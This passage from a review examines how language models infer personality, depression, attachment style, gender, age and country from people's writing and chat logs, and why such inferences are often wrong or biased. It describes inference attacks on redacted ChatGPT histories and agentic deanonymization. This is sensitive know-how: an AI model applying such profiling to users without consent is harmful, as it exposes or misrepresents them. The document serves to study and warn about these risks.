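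Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, compared five models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found none consistently better than the others. On 2,468 essays in which students wrote whatever came to mind, GPT-5.4 mini's judgements correlated with the students' questionnaire results at 0.12 to 0.22. These correlations are low partly because both the judgements and the results were only "high" or "low". If the underlying scores follow a bell curve, the average of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.26 on a full scale, close to the best Kent State results. On single Facebook posts, the models' judgements barely correlated with questionnaire results.

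Harbison and Goel suspect that the texts often contain too little evidence, which a better model couldn't fix. But most of these tests used small or older models, and stronger ones have come out since. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) similarly describes the validity of trait inference as moderate and below the standard that clinical decisions require.

Training models for the task has improved their agreement with self-reports more than using newer models has. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement rose as researchers adapted models more closely to the task, and that zero-shot models did worst. In the Kent State data, fine-tuning raised the correlation for conscientiousness to about 0.7.

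That figure deserves some caution. The participants came from five groups, such as firefighters and college students, and it is easy to tell from a transcript which group a person belongs to. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model could do well by recognizing firefighters while detecting little about how they differ from one another. Testing within each group would show how much of the correlation remains. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to any single population. They also tested the model on only a random fifth of the participants, about 100 people.

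### What the correlations mean for flagged people

Suppose a system flags the quarter of users it scores highest on some trait, and that both its scores and the true scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Flagged people who are truly in the top quarter | Flagged people who are actually below the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| 0.27 | 37 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
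| 0.44 | 45 of 100 | 27 of 100 |

At a correlation of 0.27, the best Kent State result, a flagged person is about as likely to be below the median for the trait as in the top quarter. Even the chatbot that assessed people secretly would be wrong about more than half of the people it flagged. An employer or doctor who acted on such a flag would often be treating someone according to a trait they don't have.

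### Why wrong profiles are easy to trust

A user who doubts a profile may run the prompt again, which proves little, or ask a second chatbot, which may well make the same mistake. Different models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judge independently.

The model can also explain its judgement, usually by referring to things the person really wrote, but the explanation doesn't help much in telling whether the judgement is right. Harbison and Goel examined GPT-4o mini's explanations for calling students extraverted or introverted. When it called a student extraverted, it mentioned sports or fitness 14 times when it was right and 14 times when it was wrong. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't help much either. Di Cursi and colleagues' 2025 review mentions a test in which GPT-4's confidence ratings were unreliable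 and asking for them made its predictions worse.

People may not notice errors in their own profiles. Matšenas and colleagues showed participants their scores from the chats and from the questionnaire. Participants rated both as accurate, averaging 4 out of 5, even though the two methods gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People seem to accept a range of descriptions of themselves, so a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a profile is correct.

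### Checks that expose a wrong profile

Repeat runs are still useful because they can rule a system out. If the same text gets different scores each time, at most one of them can be right. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two Gemini models on call-center conversations. The researchers, who work for the telecommunications company Orange, had the models assess callers' states from what they said and how they sounded, then checked whether each model repeated its own scores and whether the models agreed with each other. Only 31 of 213 measures passed.

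Krzemińska and colleagues distinguish between the reliability of a single score and that of an average. If a single reading of a caller's frustration had a reliability of 0.40, the average of ten would have a reliability of 0.87, which is good enough to study what frustrates callers in general. But a system that changes its tone in the middle of a call has only one reading, and much of what it reacts to would be noise.

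Their framework does not compare the scores with callers' self-reports. A measure could therefore pass both tests and still be wrong, as the models' shared errors about neuroticism show. Validating a measure requires comparing it with an outside reference such as a questionnaire. That comparison should use the kind of text the system will process in practice, since a chatbot that does well on guided interviews may be nearly useless on recipe requests. It should also report errors separately for people with low, middle and high scores, and include a run in which the model receives no text.

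Harbison and Goel's audit tests which words a prediction depends on. It changes only the input, so it works with commercial models whose inner workings are secret. A model first judges the original text. The researchers then replace most topic words with underscores, keep grammatical words and words about emotions and thinking, and have the model judge the text again. If the link between the model's judgements and the questionnaire scores disappears, it probably depended on the topic.

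They tried this on 226 forum posts in which graduate students introduced themselves. Across five models and two prompts, the models' judgements of extraversion were detectably related to the questionnaire in seven of ten cases before the masking, but in only two after it. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.06. In the essays, GPT-5.4 mini's correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to 0.12, while its correlation for agreeableness stayed at 0.15.

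A drop like this doesn't prove that the original judgement was unfounded, because masking also removes fair evidence of extraversion, such as a mention of giving a party every weekend. But developers can use it to find where the model might fail. A model that relies on hobbies may misjudge an introverted marathon runner, and will probably fail on texts that don't mention hobbies. This also matters for hiring systems, because applicants prepare what they talk about.

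### Whether self-report is a sound reference

Questionnaires record how people see themselves. Matšenas and colleagues call it circular to validate a model against questionnaire answers, because nobody can observe personality directly. A low correlation could mean that the model is wrong, the person is wrong, or both.

Ringwald and colleagues point out that people's reports about their own psychological problems correlate at only about 0.43 to 0.45 with reports by people who know them, including relatives and clinicians. Their models' correlation of 0.42 with self-reports is therefore about as high as could be expected from a human observer. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. But it also acknowledges that Wright's team did not test the models against friends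 or relatives, and instead compared the results with levels of agreement known from other research.

Ringwald and colleagues also compared the models' scores with ratings by trainee psychologists, who had interviewed all participants at the start of the study. For negative emotions such as anxiety and low mood, the two correlated at 0.54. For antagonism (hostility or manipulativeness), the correlation was below 0.15, but participants' own daily ratings matched the interviewers' no better. The researchers suggest that people don't bring up such behavior when they talk about their day, although they will admit to some of it when asked.

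Self-report is a better reference for some traits than for others. People have direct access to their worries, so a model's judgement needs very good evidence to contradict what they report about them. They are probably worse judges of how pleasant they are to others. A high correlation between the model's ratings and the questionnaire scores can also be misleading, because the text and the questionnaire answers come from the same person. Someone who wants to seem kind will present themselves that way in both, and a model that rates them as kind will look accurate even if they aren't.

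Researchers can avoid some of this by testing whether a profile predicts things outside the questionnaire. Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores were related to people's daily emotions, stress and social behavior, and to whether they had a mental health diagnosis. It is still unknown whether such scores predict outcomes such as relationships or career success better than people's own answers do. A developer who claims that a system knows users better than they know themselves would have to show this. Until then, if a model calls someone extraverted after one busy week and the person disagrees, the person is more likely to be right.

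## Traits inferred from redacted chats in four countries

Researchers collect chat histories, companies prepare them for advertising, and some end up in public datasets. Whoever shares them usually first deletes names, places and other identifying details and treats the rest as anonymous, which can put the data outside privacy law. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well this protects users. They deleted the messages in which ChatGPT users described themselves, then had a language model guess each user's country, gender and age from the remaining messages.

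These traits are demographic, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to personality. A model that can tell a Brazilian from a Nigerian can't necessarily tell an anxious person from a secure one. But the method is the same as for a zero-shot personality profile, and its mistakes are much easier to see. People know which country they live in, whereas a developer can attribute a wrong guess about someone's conscientiousness to errors in the questionnaire.

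### What a redacted history still reveals

In February 2026, Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom they recruited through the crowd-work platform Clickworker. Llama 3.3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, read the 1.24 million messages these users had written and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The count is broad and includes a remark about blocking ads in a browser. About 44% of the messages with personal information concerned work, education or habits, and about 50,000 were about moods and states of mind. Half of the users had revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

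The researchers kept only the messages that Llama had labelled safe. They then gave them back to Llama, with instructions to explain its reasoning in two or three sentences and then name a country, a gender or an age bracket. They used the same model for both steps so that any clues it found would come from messages it had already labelled safe.

The table gives the weighted F1 for each trait, the average of the F1 scores of all groups, weighted by group size. For comparison, the researchers calculated the score for always giving the most common answer and trained a conventional classifier on word frequencies, topics and stylistic features such as sentence length.

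| Trait | Always the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama was much better than the classifier at inferring users' country but hardly better at inferring their age. It correctly inferred the gender of 76% of users, while always answering "male" would have been correct for 66%, the share of participants who were men.

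For half of the users whose gender the model got right and kept right, it needed only the first 5% of their history. The median for women was 20%, higher than for men. Part of this speed is misleading, because a model that leans towards "male" is right about most men before it has learned anything about them.

The country result may also be slightly inflated. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that software removed named entities such as places and organizations, but in their methods section they describe this software as a tool for counting disclosures, and it handled only English. If the names of cities or banks stayed in the messages, they would make country much easier to guess but would hardly help with gender or age.

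Even perfect removal of names would leave many clues about the user. Someone who never mentions Brazil may write in Portuguese, and someone who never mentions Nigeria may ask about prices in naira. Weaker clues, such as preferred topics or phrasing, add up over hundreds of messages. A redaction tool can miss these because it checks each word or message separately, while a profiler reads them all together.

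This weakness has been known since at least 2023, when Staab, Vero and colleagues studied 520 public Reddit profiles in *Beyond Memorization*. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, including income, location and relationship status, and GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85% of the time. One of their examples is a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver typical of Melbourne.

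Staab and colleagues then ran the posts through a commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft, which replaced every location, date, number and organization it recognized with an asterisk. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Across the tested attributes, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the details that human readers had found easiest to spot, but by only 8 points for the hardest.

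Models newer than GPT-4 can search the web for matching information. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used one to recover some of the details that Anthropic had redacted from a set of published interviews. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), removing named identifiers is still standard practice when companies and researchers release large text collections.

A group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google searches and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories were the best source for inferring education, age and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Voting preference, the closest of these to a psychological trait, was hard to infer from any source, with a best weighted F1 of 0.52.

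### Four stereotypes behind the errors

The averages above hide large differences between groups.

| Group | Number of users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or older | 59 | 0% |

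To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model took questions about programming, Linux or finance as a sign that the user was a man. It took advanced technical skill as a sign of living in the West, and fluent English without local expressions as a sign of living in the United States. It also took an interest in modern software as a sign of youth, so it placed a user over 45 who asked about 3D modeling in a younger age bracket.

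A model's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer, but here the model's errors fit its explanations. It read 165 of the 360 women as men and only 56 of the 697 men as women. It gave no usable answer for a few of the women, so their recall is 50%, not 54%. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 113 times out of 124.

The stereotypes don't explain all of the model's guesses. It got the country wrong for 200 people, and its precision for India implies that it placed about 60 users from the other countries there. The researchers also describe Portuguese as a clue that nothing can override, yet the model identified 94% of Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories and, for unclear reasons, only 81% from the complete ones.

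More text didn't help much with women either. The model correctly identified 46% of women from a quarter of their messages and 50% from all their messages. Errors from a stereotype don't cancel out over several months as the effects of a bad day do, because a woman who writes code for a living adds more misleading evidence every week.

### How a good average can hide a bad result

Suppose a classifier predicts the gender of 700 men and 300 women. Its recall is 0.95 for men and 0.50 for women, so it correctly identifies 665 of the men and 150 of the women. It misclassifies the other 35 men as women and the other 150 women as men.

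Of the 815 people the classifier labels as men, 665 are men, a precision of 0.82. With a recall of 0.95, the F1 for men is 0.88. For women, the precision is 150 out of 185, or 0.81, but the low recall reduces the F1 to 0.62. The weighted F1 is fairly high, at 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.62, or about 0.80, even though the classifier identifies only half of the women, about as many as a coin toss would.

If the sample had contained equal numbers of men and women, and recall for each had stayed the same, the classifier's weighted F1 would have been only 0.71. A developer can therefore raise a weighted F1 by testing on more of the people the system already classifies well, without improving the system.

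The macro F1 avoids this by counting every group equally. In the four-country study, it was 0.72 instead of 0.76 for gender and 0.38 instead of 0.51 for age. These scores are less misleading, but only the separate figures for each group show which one is predicted badly.

### From the wrong country to the wrong personality

Stereotypes can also distort psychological judgements. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) had 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects translated into standard German. They showed ten language models both versions of each article, presented as the work of two writers, and asked the models to assign adjectives such as "organized" or "sloppy" to one of them.

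Both texts had the same content, so they gave no evidence that one writer was more conscientious. Still, all ten models, including GPT-5 mini, linked dialect writers to negative traits. Two of the traits tested, carelessness and closed-mindedness, come from research on the Big Five, where they are the low ends of conscientiousness and openness. The models were also biased when they had to make decisions, such as which writer should apply for a job as a psychiatrist and which for a job as a farmworker. Because the test forced the models to choose between two people, it may exaggerate the bias they would show when writing about one person. But more than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, so even a small bias would affect many profiles.

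Models also guess users' traits when nobody has asked for a profile. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user asked three small open models for advice on food, hobbies and similar topics. They then applied a simple classifier to the models' internal activations to detect what the models had inferred about the user. Topics stereotypically linked to a gender or race shifted these inferences, sometimes even when the user had stated a different identity. For example, a model classed a man who liked designing clothes as a woman.

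Models also infer groups from traits. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent people to match. Most of the invented people were young, educated, white and Western. When the answers showed the highest possible score for psychoticism, a scale for traits such as hostility and impulsiveness, several models invented too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. Such a model might also rate real LGBTQ+ users as more hostile, but that would need a separate test.

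### Signs of depression that depend on the group

Group differences can come from language as well as from stereotypes. People in different groups may express the same state of mind in different words, and a system can then fail even if the model has no prejudice.

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues collected Facebook posts from 868 Americans who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups were similar in age and gender. White participants with more severe depression used more "I" words. Among Black participants, depression was unrelated to the number of "I" words and to several kinds of negative language, such as words about feeling worthless or like an outsider.

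A model trained on the White participants' posts reached a correlation of 0.39 with the questionnaire for other White participants but only 0.13 for Black participants, or about 15% and 2% of shared variance. A model trained on Black participants' posts did no better for Black participants (0.13), so the common advice to balance the training data would not have helped in this case.

Rai told Penn Today that such a model may need more data from Black people, or that stigma may keep them from showing signs of depression on social media. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, also suspects that the public setting matters, because people who expect prejudice have good reason to keep such feelings out of their posts. If so, the gap could be smaller in chatbot conversations, which feel private, though that would also make Black users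 easier to profile.

The 2024 result also raises a question about a finding in attachment research. Wang's group linked "I" words to attachment anxiety, but its sample was too small to show whether the link holds in every ethnic group.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) trained a small language model to detect depression from transcripts of clinical interviews. It identified 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed African Americans and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. But only three Hispanic participants had depression, and a system that normally finds 60% of cases would miss all three about 6% of the time. The zero is therefore a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate. GPT-4o mini did better overall and did best on African Americans, but differences between the groups remained.

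Language and situation matter as well as race. Korean speakers often leave out the word for "I" when the subject is clear, which may be why "I" words were unrelated to the severity of depression in *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a study of Korean patients. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* found that the relation between speech and some symptoms differed greatly between White patients and everyone else, but not for hallucinations or suspiciousness. *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* found no language feature consistently tied to depression or anxiety across eight writing tasks, so some markers may fail even within one group when the writing topic changes.

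But a few signs may be more general. *This and that in depression* describes a task in which people choose "this" or "that" for each word in a series. A single model classified self-reported depression from these choices across seven languages, though the number of participants varied greatly between languages.

General-purpose chatbots also seem to apply one standard picture of depression to every culture. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), models asked about depression in different cultures gave largely the same ranking of symptoms each time, even where clinical research has found differences. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Chinese versions of the same material and warns that shifts in the models' judgements could lead to unequal screening.

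### Finding the errors and limiting them

The basic check is to report recall and precision for every group, along with the number of people in it. Results should also be reported for combinations of groups where the errors suggest it. For example, Zaman and Garimella's overall figure for women probably overstates performance for women who work in technology.

An experiment by Junias and colleagues shows that equal results across groups are not enough. They retrained their model in two ways, one that focused on whichever group the model was handling worst and one that penalized differences between groups. The table also gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of depressed people the model finds and the share of other people it correctly clears. Guessing gives a score of 0.50.

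| Version of the model | Recall: White | Recall: African American | Recall: Hispanic | Balanced accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.75, 0.71, 0.50 |
| Focus on the worst group | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.65, 0.72, 0.78 |
| Penalty for differences | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.58 |

The penalty produced nearly identical recall across groups, but only because the model called almost everyone depressed. Judged by recall gaps alone, it would look like the fairest of the three systems. Focusing on the group with the worst results worked better, though it did somewhat worse for White participants. It still produced many false alarms. Only 24% of the Hispanic participants it flagged had depression.

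A system also needs testing on the people who will use it. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model identified the country of 95% of users in India but was wrong about almost half of those in Pakistan. Had they recruited only in India, they would have overstated its accuracy for Pakistan. Research on depression screening has the same problem on a larger scale. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* reviewed ten studies and found that nearly 80% of the participants were either older Mandarin speakers in Chinese clinics or English-speaking students who used a Romanian chatbot. Only two of the studies examined their systems' errors.

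The questionnaire needs checking too, because its statements may not mean the same thing in every group. For example, where couples rarely talk about love, an anxious person might well disagree with the attachment questionnaire's statement about needing reassurance from a partner. To test for this, researchers compare people from two groups with the same overall level of the trait. If one group still rates a statement lower, the statement is also measuring something else, and a profiling system trained on the scores will reproduce the distortion. Comparing the system's accuracy across groups can't reveal this alone, because a system that perfectly reproduces biased scores looks accurate for every group.

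Another safeguard is to let the system decline to answer. The prompts in the four-country study offered only "male" or "female", so the model had to pick one even when its only evidence was an interest in Linux. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should stay neutral about users who have said nothing about themselves. They also steered the models' internal numbers back towards what users had stated, but this requires access to those numbers.

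Letting a system abstain when its confidence is low may not prevent stereotyping, because language models estimate their own confidence poorly and a stereotype may produce a very confident mistake. A developer could instead require evidence beyond the topic of a conversation. The developer should then report how often the system abstains for each group. If it declines to judge 10% of men and 60% of women, its remaining answers may be equally accurate for both, but most women will get nothing from a service that depends on those answers.

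Sometimes it is better not to infer a trait at all. The Indian participants had also stated their caste, but Zaman and Garimella decided not to have the model predict it because they feared this would legitimize automated caste profiling and reinforce old hierarchies. Their study therefore doesn't show how well such profiling works or whom it would harm. With participants' consent, researchers can still use stated caste to check whether guesses about income or education are worse for some castes, without having a model guess caste.

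### The dilemma of accuracy

Zaman and Garimella describe two opposite harms. The model exposes users who fit its stereotypes, such as young men who write software, and misrepresents those who don't. Correcting one harm makes the other worse. If the invented classifier above improved its recall for women from 0.50 to 0.95, it would stop misclassifying 135 women but would reveal their gender, which they had not mentioned.

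Correct and wrong labels are both more serious when they concern psychological traits. Someone correctly labeled as anxiously attached becomes easier to exploit, and someone wrongly labeled as careless because of their dialect may lose a job. People usually can't tell whether the system has labeled them correctly. An accurate profile may also do more harm than an inaccurate one, even if it is fair in every statistical sense, so closing the gap between groups is not a reason to build the system.

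Which harm is worse depends on the purpose. In a clinic where patients have asked for depression screening, missing the depressed Hispanic patients denies them care, so higher recall helps them. When an advertiser profiles people without asking, higher recall benefits the advertiser but mostly harms the additional people identified.

Protective uses fall somewhere in between. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI places every user it detects as under 18 in a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Detection errors can give teenagers the adult version or adults the restricted one. Being wrongly restricted is annoying for an adult but fairly easy to notice and dispute. A company that labelled its users anxious or insecure would have much more trouble making its mistakes visible to them.

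Better anonymization could prevent some of these inferences. *AgentDoxx* lists several methods that rewrite a text instead of deleting words from it. In one, a language model plays the attacker, and the text is rewritten again as long as the model still finds clues. Another, IncogniText, changes the text so that the attacker reaches a wrong answer. That may be acceptable for hiding a location, but it is less attractive for personality, because a third party who reads the rewritten text could end up with a confident but false description of a real person.

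Zaman and Garimella therefore recommend that, beyond filtering, data holders keep chat histories in controlled environments, bind researchers to agreements that forbid profiling, and run inference attacks on the filtered text to see what can still be inferred from it. These tests should cover psychological traits as well as demographic ones, because a dataset that hides where people live may still show who feels lonely.

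## An attachment classifier trained on simulated interviews

Because filtering leaves so much revealing information in a chat history, some developers try to train profiling systems without any real conversations. In 2024, Soares and colleagues at the company Tetricus Labs trained attachment classifiers on simulated Adult Attachment Interviews and tested them on real ones.

Soares and colleagues generated their synthetic data from written descriptions of fictional people. Developers can also derive synthetic data from real records, but that data may leak information about the people in the records. The team used fictional people because patient data is slow and expensive to obtain, and a young company may run out of money before it has enough.

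### Sixty invented childhoods

GPT-4 first wrote a profile of each fictional person, including a job, siblings and three adjectives for each parent. One person was Leonard Fitzgerald, a 45-year-old architect whose father was described as "Hardworking, Strict, Impatient". GPT-4 then turned each profile into ten childhood memories. In one of Leonard's, his father scolds him harshly over unfinished homework, and Leonard goes to his room and vows to prove his father wrong.

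The researchers also assigned each person an attachment style, which they described in two sentences. Avoidant people keep their distance and play down past closeness. Preoccupied people need reassurance, fear abandonment and dwell on moments of insecurity. Secure people are comfortable with intimacy and see their memories "through a lens of safety and trust". The researchers instructed the model to answer in a way that matched the description without mentioning it.

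The researchers simulated 60 people, 20 for each attachment style. An interviewer program asked them 19 questions in a fixed order, such as what they did as children when they were upset. Before each answer, the software picked the three memories closest in meaning to the last four messages and added them to the prompt. The researchers produced one set of 60 interviews with GPT-4 and another with Claude 3 Opus. The 120 interviews took about two minutes each, or around four hours in total. Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues estimate that 120 real interviews would take one person about nine months.

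The researchers then averaged the embeddings of all the answers in each interview and trained four simple classifiers on these averages. Two were versions of logistic regression, which multiplies each of an average's 1,536 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The third combined the votes of 500 decision trees, and the fourth was a small neural network.

### Moving the invented interviews closer to the real ones

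On a map of the embeddings, the simulated interviews formed a separate cluster for each style, but all were far from the real interviews. To close the gap, Soares and colleagues subtracted the average simulated embedding from the average embedding of 17 real transcripts, then added the difference to every simulated embedding. For example, if one of the 1,536 numbers in an embedding averages 0.02 in the real transcripts and 0.05 in the simulated ones, that number falls by 0.03 in every simulated embedding.

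This shift can correct a difference from real people that all the simulated people share, such as a more polished way of speaking. But it keeps the distances between the simulated interviews the same, so it can't make the simulated people more varied or the attachment styles less distinct.

The researchers tested the classifiers on nine other real transcripts, which mental health professionals had labelled as avoidant (four), preoccupied (three) or secure (two). All 26 transcripts came from one study of young adults at the Anna Freud Centre in London. For comparison, the researchers also trained the classifiers on the labelled transcripts, using eight at a time and testing on the ninth. The table shows the AUC for each combination.

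| Training data | Logistic regression, using few of the numbers | Logistic regression, using all numbers | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interviews | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, not shifted | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, shifted | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus, not shifted | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus, shifted | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

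The best classifier trained on simulated interviews scored 0.78, and the best one trained on interviews with real people scored 0.74. Soares and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data alone works about as well as training on human data.

### How little nine people can settle

Two of the nine people were secure and seven were not, so the AUC for the secure style is based on only 14 pairs, each of which changes it by 0.07. Ranking the nine people at random would get at least 11 of the 14 pairs right, for an AUC of 0.79 or more, one time in six.

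If the AUCs in the table are unweighted averages over the three styles, swapping the ranking of two pairs for the secure style would change the average by about 0.05, which is more than the gap between 0.78 and 0.74.

The comparison also favored the synthetic data. The researchers tried 16 combinations of synthetic data and classifier but only four with real data, and the best of 16 results is likely to owe more to chance than the best of four. Whenever a secure person was left out for testing, the classifier trained on real data had just one secure person to learn from. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of labelled interviews may have made training on real data look worse than it is.

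All 16 synthetic combinations did better than guessing, which suggests that the simulated interviews contain some useful information. But every combination ranked the same nine people, so the results are much weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be.

### Styles that were too easy to tell apart

Training on more simulated interviews helped slightly at first, then stopped helping. Soares and colleagues suspect that the simulated styles were so distinct that a few examples of each were enough. Real people's changing moods and mixed feelings about their parents can hide their attachment style, but a language model follows its instructions in every answer.

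*CoMPosT* (2023), which presents a method for detecting caricature in simulations, describes a caricature as exaggerating someone's defining characteristics in a way that makes them easier to identify. The simulated interviews seem to fit this definition. A classifier trained on them learns to recognize very pronounced cases, but many real people fall somewhere in between.

The simulated interviews may also have exaggerated the wrong features of the attachment styles. Coders of the real interview pay close attention to how people talk, but the prompt for preoccupied people mostly listed feelings, such as fear of abandonment, which are closer to what questionnaires measure. Since results from the interview and the questionnaires barely correlate, a model could play an anxious person convincingly without talking like someone a coder would call preoccupied.

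Several technical choices removed further evidence about how people talk:

- The researchers deleted the marks for pauses from the real transcripts, along with all answers under ten words. A curt "I don't really remember" may be typical of a dismissing speaker.
- Every simulated answer had to be one paragraph long, although coders treat long-windedness as a sign of preoccupied attachment.
- Averaging the answers hides contradictions. *Securely stressed* notes that secure speakers stand out mainly because they can give a full account without contradicting themselves. If someone calls their mother loving and later describes being afraid of her, the average embedding only blends the two answers.

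The simulated childhoods were also biased. According to the prompt, the memories "must include traumatic events like abuse, death or severe diseases like cancer" and must not be too optimistic, and the adjectives describing the parents had to include negative ones. So everyone in the training data had a troubled childhood, including the people with secure attachment. It is unclear how the classifier would treat a real person with an uneventful childhood.

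Despite the trauma it included, the simulation left out the unresolved class. The coding system in *Psychopathological and Psychosocial Risk Profile, Styles of Interaction and Mentalization* also has a class for interviews that show contradictory states of mind. The classifier would have to force each interview from either class into one of its three styles.

The profile prompt also listed "gay" as a gender, next to male, female and non-binary. But anyone who reads the prompt can find such mistakes, and a developer can correct them and generate new interviews within hours. Finding and correcting a bias in real interviews takes much longer, because it may require recruiting different people. This advantage of simulated data is limited to biases that someone wrote into the prompt. Biases from the language model itself are harder to see.

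### Comparing simulated people with real ones

In *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity*, an early test of such biases, Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write 3,120 posts about the main source of stress in a depressed person's life, and specified the person's race and gender. They compared the posts with 2,607 answers that patients had given to a similar question.

Eight of the eleven main topics in the posts also appeared in the patients' answers, including work, money and health. Some group differences also matched, such as health and relationships being more common topics among women in both sets. But money worries were more common among men in the posts and among women in the patients' answers. GPT-3 also wrote about racism and police violence, especially for African Americans, although these were not among the topics in the patients' answers. Other research has linked hostile police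 encounters to depressed mood, so the connection has some support, but GPT-3 may have assigned the topic by race too readily.

None of the posts mentioned suicide or self-harm, which real patients do bring up, so a depression detector trained on them would have no examples of the most urgent cases. Mori and colleagues think restrictions on the model may explain the omission. They advise against using the posts to supplement human data, since this could reinforce biases.

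GPT-3 is outdated, but later models have similar problems. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports studies with 3,200 participants in which four models misrepresented demographic groups and made their members seem too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) attributes this sameness to training, which teaches a model to predict the most probable text. The model acts as an "average persona" that gets typical behavior right but leaves out much of the variation.

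*The Average Patient* (2026) measured this variation for 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model filled in questionnaires as a person with a given condition and severity. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, people rate nine symptoms from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total can reach 27. Real people with the same total often have different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and can't concentrate.

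Across all the questionnaires, real people with the same total varied 1.5 to 11 times more than simulated patients. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, 99% to 100% of the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real people. The models also made patients too ill. When told to play someone with mild depression, they produced a median total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

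People imitated injured students better than the models did. In an earlier study, researchers told uninjured students to fake an injury to get a tuition discount. These students answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as injured students with the same total score, while the models that played injured students did so at most 0.37 times as often. People who fake an illness seem to know that patients don't have every symptom.

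The paper explains the sameness with an information budget. Simulated people can differ from one another only if their descriptions differ in ways that affect the answers, or if individual answers are random. As a formula:

H(answers) ≤ I(description; answers) + the sum of H(single answer | description)

H measures variety in bits, and I measures how much information from the description reaches the answers. A prompt that names one of four severities contains at most 2 bits, and one that names one of three attachment styles contains at most 1.6. Individual simulated answers also had little randomness, with 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people.

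The profiles and memories of Soares and colleagues' simulated people gave the model much more detail, but that detail matters only if the model uses it. In *The Average Patient*, adding an invented name, age, job and source of stress to the prompts raised the median variety only from 16% to 23% of the level among real patients. Telling the models that people differ raised it to 29%, but a classifier could still distinguish the simulated patients from real ones just as easily. Showing the models five real people's answers worked best, raising it to 48%.

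Larger models did not reliably simulate more varied people. Training a model specifically to play personas may not solve the problem either. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), one such method made the simulated population even less varied without making individual personas more accurate.

### Plausible patients in an impossible population

Simulated people can be convincing individually even if they are unrealistic as a group. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in questionnaires 28,800 times across 120 demographic groups. Of the simulated patients with elevated depression scores, 97.3% met a basic diagnostic rule about which symptoms must be present. A clinician who read a few of these cases would probably have found nothing wrong.

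Eighteen percent of the simulated patients reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults. But none of the 14,400 simulated patients who were not transgender had severe depression. About one adult in 170 is severely depressed, so a random sample of that size would include about 85 severe cases.

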